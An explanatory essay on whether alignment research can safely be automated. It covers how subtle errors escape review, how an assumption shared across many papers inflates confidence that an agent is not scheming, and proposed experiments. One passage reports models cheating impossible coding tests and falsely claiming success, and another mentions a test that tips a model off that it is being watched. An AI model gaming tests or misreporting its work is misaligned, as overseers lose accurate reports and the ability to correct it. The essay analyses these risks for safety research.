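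The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy research tasks. Crisp tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid. For fuzzy tasks, nobody can write down exactly what counts as success, though people may still judge it reliably, as they do when deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The dangerous tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and more reviewers with the same training would not have corrected them.

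A safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. The first is deciding what a measurement implies. A developer can't test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a real catastrophe, so the team has to test something else, such as honesty in staged conversations, and judge how well the results predict its behavior in the real case. The second is combining many uncertain results whose errors may be related.

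In most of science, later experiments expose mistakes like the one about ether. In alignment research, people might discover that an assessment was overconfident only by deploying the misaligned model.

Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research could be harder to find.

The first is optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. If training on their feedback removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The reports now have half as many errors, but the same reviewers catch only 18% of them. The number of errors they find has fallen from 50 to 9, so if they judge the reports by that number, they will greatly overestimate how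 much the agent has improved.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer reading the experiment's design would not notice this mistake.

Copies of a model also share more of their errors than different people do. They produce far more papers, so reviewers have less time for each one and more hidden connections between papers to find. Finally, a solution for a very capable model may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all.

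On coding tasks that the researchers had made impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch, but they worry about what will happen when the tasks become harder to check.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A small calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Agent $N+1$ is scheming, and the team writes ten papers. Each paper will be reassuring if the agent is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring by mistake if it is. All ten turn out to be reassuring.

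If the papers' mistakes are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The chance that the agent is scheming is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.02\%.$$

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. A scheming agent would then pass all ten with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 10%. The chance that an agent that passed all ten is scheming would be about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than without the shared theory.

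The team could not detect the difference from a single paper, which would wrongly reassure them 55% of the time instead of 50%. More papers would not help much, because even a thousand would leave the risk at about 2.4%. The team would do better to test the theory, since halving the chance that it is wrong would roughly halve the risk. But they first have to notice that the papers share this theory, and the copies of Agent $N$ that wrote the papers may not be the best judges of that.

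A developer could ask Agent $N$ to pick out the few most important papers for people to study properly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then face the problem of trusting the agent's selection instead of the problem of combining the evidence.

### Reasons for optimism

Jan Leike, one of the researchers on the weak-to-strong study, has argued since 2022 that people need to build only one system that is aligned enough, and good enough at alignment research, to help align future models. He expects checking the system's work to be easier than doing it. The study supports him to some extent, since the team spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than it would have spent inventing them.

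However, that evidence comes from a task with hidden labels, which let the researchers measure whether a method worked. For tasks that are harder to score, they hope that better weak-to-strong methods would provide the supervision. For example, people could judge research proposals imperfectly, and a strong model would learn good judgement from their flawed verdicts. This would avoid much of the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but someone would have to know that the method still worked on a task where nobody can score the result. The best method's score fell from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on coding, which doesn't inspire confidence that people can predict whether a method will work on a new task.

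In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is hopeful but far from certain that we can. He distinguishes experimental work, which people can check fairly well, from conceptual work, which they often can't. Agents could do the experimental work first, including studies of how training generalises and of better ways to oversee models. This would help people evaluate the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend studying generalisation, but doubt that the two kinds of work separate so cleanly. Even an agent that runs routine safety tests has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret a transcript. Hundreds of these decisions could be slightly wrong in the same direction before anyone reached the conceptual work.

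In Redwood Research's account of deferring to AIs, a developer would rely on agents that had passed its tests of capability and alignment, much as a patient relies on a surgeon with a good record. People wouldn't need to follow every argument, which answers the objection that some arguments will be too hard for them. If the agents were better than people at hard-to-supervise tasks and were trying to get them right, they might themselves notice the assumption that the ten papers share. But testing the agents' judgement then becomes the most important fuzzy task, and people have to complete it before they can safely defer.

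Baig and colleagues say that automating safety research may become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to deal with the risks. Without agents, people might then have to rush their assessments, which could easily be worse than assessments done with agents. This is a good practical reason to use agents, but it is no reason to believe a reassuring number they help produce.

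Experiments could address some of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts and agents research questions that scientists answered only after the agents' training data ended, then varying how the team divides and reviews the work. The correct answers exist, but neither the people nor the agents know them. They also suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This second experiment would show which errors each kind of review misses, including errors in how the papers fit together rather than in any single paper.
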